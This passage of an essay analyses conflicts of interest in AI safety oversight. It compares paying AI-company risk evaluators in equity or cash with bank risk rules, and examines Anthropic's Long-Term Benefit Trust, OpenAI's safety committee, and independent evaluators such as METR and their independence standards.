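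The European guideline that pay in control functions should be mostly fixed would be easier to apply, but AI companies are far from meeting it. If OpenAI's head of preparedness received the advertised salary of $555,000 and only the company's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock, stock would make up nearly three-quarters of total pay.

Bank rules also limit the value of an award only on the day the bank makes it, which is a problem when valuations rise fast. Lehman's shares took 13 years to rise about 17-fold. Anthropic's rose up to six-and-a-half-fold in 14 months, so a $100,000 award of shares at the start could have grown to as much as $650,000. Even with a limit that looked strict at the time of the award, a tester could soon hold a stake worth several years' salary. To prevent this, an AI company would have to limit the current value of a person's holding as well as the size of each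 new grant.

Shareholders are also more exposed to the relevant danger in banking than in AI. Bank regulators most fear the failure of a large bank, which usually wipes out its shareholders. Even so, banks whose chief executives owned more stock did no better in the crisis. An AI company could survive an accident that harmed many people, so there is less reason to expect owning its shares to make anyone careful.

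Bank supervisors can also demand to see a bank's pay policies, question its risk staff and order changes. No regulator has comparable powers over how AI companies pay their safety staff. An AI company that voluntarily adopted the bank rules would have to enforce them itself, and could relax them when it wanted to recruit someone expensive or release a model quickly.

Under EU law, a bank's executives cannot remove the head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. Antoncic had no such protection at Lehman. An AI company could give its head of safety the same protection without changing anyone's pay, but it would do little if the board approved whatever the chief executive wanted.

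## Proposals to pay overseers without equity

Bank examiners and external auditors don't own shares in the companies they check. Adam Scholl (2024) proposed a similar arrangement for AI companies in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. He argued that almost everyone at these companies whose job is to warn of danger would lose a lot of money by doing so, and that the companies could avoid this "simply by compensating risk evaluators in cash instead". He considered their failure to do this a more basic problem than the technical ones AI safety researchers usually debate.

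No major AI company appears to have adopted the idea, though a company could have made private arrangements with a few individuals. People discussing Scholl's post pointed to job advertisements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that offered equity for safety jobs. OpenAI's December 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness also offered equity. One reader thought the post useful because the change looked easy, so outsiders could learn something from whether companies made it. But the discussion produced several good reasons to refuse, so this would not be a fair test.

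### What cash would cost

An early objection to replacing equity with cash was that AI companies didn't have enough of it. One commenter estimated in 2024 that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 1,000 such employees would cost roughly $600 million a year. Another commenter replied that only a small fraction of these employees evaluate risks. For 100 evaluators, the cost would be about $60 million a year.

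Anthropic could easily afford that now. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so it takes in $60 million about every eight hours. Paying 100 evaluators even $1.5 million each, OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025, would cost less than one day of Anthropic's revenue. Cash need not cost shareholders more than equity, because instead of giving staff $60 million of new shares, a company can sell those shares to investors and pay staff with the proceeds.

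Setting a fair cash replacement for shares is harder when a company is growing very fast. If an Anthropic evaluator had taken $600,000 in cash instead of shares in September 2025, when the company was valued at $183 billion, the forgone shares would have been worth up to $3.9 million by the listing. The company's valuation had risen about eightfold by then, and the value of each share had risen at most six-and-a-half-fold. For 100 evaluators, the shortfall on one year's grants would be up to $330 million.

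Anthropic could not make up the difference afterwards without recreating the conflict of interest, because evaluators' pay would again depend on the valuation if they expected extra cash whenever the share price rose. The company could offer more cash at the start, perhaps $900,000 in place of $600,000 of shares, but nobody knew in September 2025 whether the shares would rise or fall, or by how much.

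New recruits may find it easier to accept cash instead of shares now that Anthropic has listed. Another eightfold rise would take its valuation to about $12 trillion, so new recruits probably have less to lose than those who joined in 2025. But they could use the cash to buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, so the company would have to forbid that.

Changing future pay also does not affect the stock employees already own. If a tester with $44 million of stock received their next $600,000 grant in cash instead of shares, their stake would be only about 1% smaller. Early employees would reduce their stakes much more by selling stock they already own.

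### Whether a costly warning is more believable

Some people think evaluators should own shares because a warning would then cost them money, which might persuade colleagues to take it seriously. A commenter who described this argument called it the strongest objection they knew of to paying evaluators in cash, but still thought companies should do so.

To illustrate the two sides' disagreement, suppose one model in ten is dangerous. Suppose also that an evaluator paid in cash warns readily, while one paid in shares warns only when the evidence is strong.

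| | Paid in cash | Paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of a warning if the model is safe | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous, given a warning | 33% | 57% |
| Dangerous models stopped if the company acts on 33% of the first evaluator's warnings and 57% of the second's | 30% | 34% |
| Dangerous models stopped if the company acts on every warning | 90% | 60% |

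The shareholder's warnings are more believable, but only because that evaluator warns less often and fails to warn about four in ten dangerous models. The two evaluators stop about the same number of dangerous models if executives decide case by case how seriously to take a warning. If the company has promised to act on every warning, the evaluator paid in cash stops far more, but the company delays 20% of its safe models instead of 5%.

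One reply to the objection was that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, and that if its response depends on how much the evaluator has sacrificed, its risk management is already broken. The first commenter agreed, but did not expect companies to work that way and thought good rules were hard to write in advance. Cash pay and binding rules therefore work best together, because a company that adopted cash pay alone might get more warnings and ignore more of them.

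The argument for shares also holds only if colleagues believe the evaluator cares about the money. Losing it proves little about someone known not to care about wealth. Staff without shares can still make a sacrifice by resigning from a well-paid job. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested stock when he left Anthropic, which Mills thought raised the stakes of his resignation. But if Anthropic had paid him only in cash, he would still have given up a large salary.

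### Who counts as an evaluator

The commenter also worried that separate pay would mark evaluators as outsiders. Employees may accept a costly decision more readily from someone they see as one of their own than from a member of a rival "AI safety" tribe. But evaluators who feel close to their colleagues may also judge those colleagues' models more kindly. In Moore's experiments, agents favoured the client they worked for even when paid a flat fee.

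A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Testers and people who write risk reports clearly count. Engineers who build safeguards, managers who set the testing schedule and researchers who sometimes help with a test are harder to classify. If moving into an evaluation job meant giving up shares, fewer people would move between teams, and evaluators might know less about how the models work. Another participant replied that companies should define these responsibilities anyway.

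Too narrow a definition of overseers would leave out the executives and founders who decide whether to release a model. Paying 100 testers in cash would not affect the Anthropic co-founders' holdings, each worth $19.9 billion at the listing price. One participant wanted all technical and policy staff to go without equity, so that fewer people had a reason to rationalise unsafe decisions, but thought this might be too expensive.

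Joe Carlsmith, who had accepted equity at Anthropic despite the conflict of interest, discussed the question with Scholl in 2025. He separated several policies that are easy to confuse:

- AI companies could pay all their staff in cash.
- They could pay only safety staff in cash, but as much in total as other staff.
- They could pay safety staff much less than other staff.
- They could keep paying everyone in equity, while safety staff came under informal pressure to refuse it.

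The last two proposals would both make safety work less attractive to recruits, particularly researchers who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money. Carlsmith thought that many strong AI researchers might be in this group. Another weakness of voluntary refusal is that the people most willing to give up money may already be the least influenced by it. A few evaluators could then hold no shares while the colleagues most at risk of bias kept theirs.

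METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, provides some evidence on recruiting without equity. It offers "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" but has no shares to give. If equity makes up two-thirds of an $850,000 package, someone who moves to METR for the same base salary gives up about $570,000 a year. METR has still hired well-known researchers, including at least one from OpenAI. But it had only about 35 employees in September 2026, so its example doesn't show that a company could staff a much larger team on the same terms.

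### Other ways to pay

The table compares company shares and cash with two other forms of pay for someone with a $1 million award. It assumes that a delay would lower the company's share price by 2%, that an accident would halve it, and that neither would affect other companies.

| Form of pay | Loss from a delay | Loss from an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Cash | None | None |
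| A fund with 3% of its money in the company | $600 | $15,000 |
| Deferred cash, lost after an accident | None | $1 million |

A diversified fund lets staff share in general economic growth and removes almost all of the conflict of interest. They still have a stake in the AI industry, because most broad funds own shares in large technology companies. A safety finding that alarmed investors about AI in general would cost them more than the table suggests. One participant in the discussion with Carlsmith thought people who assess AI risks should ideally avoid all such investments. The participant accepted that this was difficult, and that staff usually have much more influence over their own employer's value.

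Deferred cash gives an evaluator a strong reason to prevent accidents, but may make them too cautious. An evaluator who loses $1 million after an accident but nothing after a needless delay has a financial reason to block every model. They also have a reason to hide an accident or blame somebody else for it. A company could limit the penalty to people who had ignored clear evidence, but it would then need a trusted judge to identify them. A four-year deferral also wouldn't cover a danger that appears in the fifth year.

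A preset sale is more useful for people who already own shares. US securities rules allow insiders to schedule future sales while they have no important private information. Safety staff may learn about a dangerous model before investors do, and the fixed dates stop them from choosing to sell just before the news comes out. But the conflict lasts until the final sale. Someone who sells $44 million of stock in equal parts over two years still has $22 million after the first year, at a constant price. Staff may also owe a lot of tax when they sell, and Anthropic's lock-up limits how quickly they can sell.

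One participant suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, built AI that safely brought enormous benefits. It would pay nothing for a profitable but harmful model. If it paid out whichever company succeeded, holders would have little reason to favour their own employer. But they would still gain nothing if everyone stopped building advanced AI, so windfall equity would not remove a bias against stopping. Somebody would also have to decide when AI was safe and beneficial enough to trigger the payment.

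Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until someone proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. That would exclude anyone without savings, and those who took part could run short of money and come under pressure from anyone offering it. It would also work badly for the worst dangers, because if a company heeds a correct warning, there may never be proof that the warning was correct.

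Recusal, or stepping aside from decisions that affect one's own money, is simple when few people have a conflict. Nearly everyone at an AI company has one, so recusal would leave almost nobody to do the work. Disclosing conflicts avoids this problem, but in laboratory experiments, people who were told about an adviser's conflict often still didn't discount the biased advice enough.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

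An AI company can give people who own none of its shares authority over its safety staff, without changing how it pays them. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose, and the trustees can elect a majority of the company's directors.

A trustee can still hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer. Anthropic did not give details of his pay when it announced the move, but its employees' pay normally includes equity.

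Cuéllar's move shows that a ban on shares is incomplete without a rule on later employment, though nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his decisions as a trustee. A trustee who sees a 10% chance of getting a job with $10 million of stock has an expected gain of $1 million, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. A waiting period would reduce this incentive. US law, for example, makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined.

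People who do have a stake can also overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's registration statement that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of stock, Class F, and can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. The Trust would take control only after enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its trustees may be well qualified to choose sensible directors but less able to tell whether a risk report is wrong.

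Requiring employees' support provides some protection against the founders acting alone. But employees held an estimated $232 billion of stock at the listing price. If the trustees' directors wanted to delay a model at great cost to the company, both groups that could overrule the Trust would have a financial reason to do so.

### OpenAI's directors and safety committee

From 2019, OpenAI allowed only a minority of its nonprofit's directors to have a financial stake in the business, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI later said that its independent directors held no equity. Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 were independent, and employees with a lot of equity forced them to reverse the decision within days.

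In September 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, the power to delay a release over safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the committee remained part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter kept his seat on the nonprofit's board but did not join the company's board, which kept him further from commercial decisions.

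The Foundation, however, owned about 26% of the company after the reorganisation, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. A 2% fall in the company's value would have cost it about $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. A committee member with no shares might therefore still hesitate to delay a model, like an employee who has pledged their shares to charity. The Foundation could reduce this conflict by selling part of its stake, but it would then have less influence over the company.

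### Outside evaluators with inside access

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need independence, which means they "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". However, Anthropic pays its own safety staff partly in equity.

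In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, calls for evaluation organisations that AI companies do not own or govern, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. The Forum also asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, but doesn't specifically forbid their staff to own shares.

Two of the organisations OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess it from the inside have stricter rules for individuals. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they, their spouse or a dependent has a "significant financial interest" in that developer, but does not define "significant". Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone Apollo considers to have a financial interest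 in the company under evaluation, and sets no minimum size. SecureBio, which works with Anthropic, promises to disclose potential conflicts and never to accept funding that depends on its results.

Under METR's broader test, staff should list every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). This can cover friendships and job offers as well as shares, but it depends on METR's staff judging how much an outsider would trust them.

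Evaluators can also have a financial conflict without owning shares. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. If Anthropic's share price fell sharply, its employees might give less. Transluce also now assesses OpenAI while depending on money from the staff of OpenAI's main competitor. It deserves credit for publishing these figures, which reveal a conflict that a ban on owning shares would not address.

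The organisations disagree about whether to take money from the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research generally asks for payment at market rates because it believes evaluators should earn a fair return for their work. METR accepts neither payment from AI companies nor donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this access is worth millions of dollars and that METR is therefore not financially independent. Free access is less tempting than cash because METR's staff can't spend it on themselves, but much of METR's research would be harder without it.

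Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. That seems hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture could lose revenue if its evaluators' findings put customers off Claude, even if none of those evaluators owned Anthropic shares.

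The AI Evaluator Forum has also published a detailed standard, AEF-1, which several evaluators follow. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in it. The standard's checklist asks whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats financial interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also gives a hypothetical example of an evaluator who gives their shares to a sister. The standard covers shares owned by a spouse or dependent, but no question on the checklist would reveal this transfer.

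Some of these gaps have come up in practice. One person who worked on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about current employment, and Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's disclosures. He also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, in April 2025. Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. It is unclear whether the investment gives Anthropic any control over Goodfire.

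Evaluators without shares also depend on the company for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which followed a trial assessment of four AI companies, acknowledged that METR's work relied on good relationships with them and that this had influenced some of its choices. METR let companies withdraw without public disclosure, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its main findings. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness makes them more believable, but the same pressure could affect a less open evaluator.

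A company's control over information can limit an evaluator more directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on much of that evidence, which makes its independence more important.

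Gyges goes further and argues that METR cannot seriously check Anthropic at all, because it is too small, has close social ties to AI company staff and can stay only as long as Anthropic allows. Anthropic's chief executive has cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its supervisor to leave. METR could still be useful without the power to stop a release, because a second opinion from people without shares would help readers notice if Anthropic's own reports were too optimistic. A Tech Policy Press article on a plan to fund independent assessments warns that small evaluators can become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Independent funding would reduce that dependence, but only a legal right of access could stop a company from shutting its evaluators out.

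### Collin Burns and the US government

Government overseers face much stricter rules. US law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a researcher who leaves an AI company to oversee the industry usually has to part with their shares. In April 2026 Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly gave up Anthropic equity to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced AI models, but he was out of the job within days.

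*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models, which may have counted against Burns, but the department did not say so. Fall resigned after about three months, according to the Daily Signal.

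The value of the equity Burns gave up is not public, but it could have more than tripled by the listing. He does not seem to have lost the job because of his shares, but other researchers may be less willing to give up theirs for a post that the government can withdraw before they have properly started. A fixed term, or compensation if that happens, would make the risk easier to accept.
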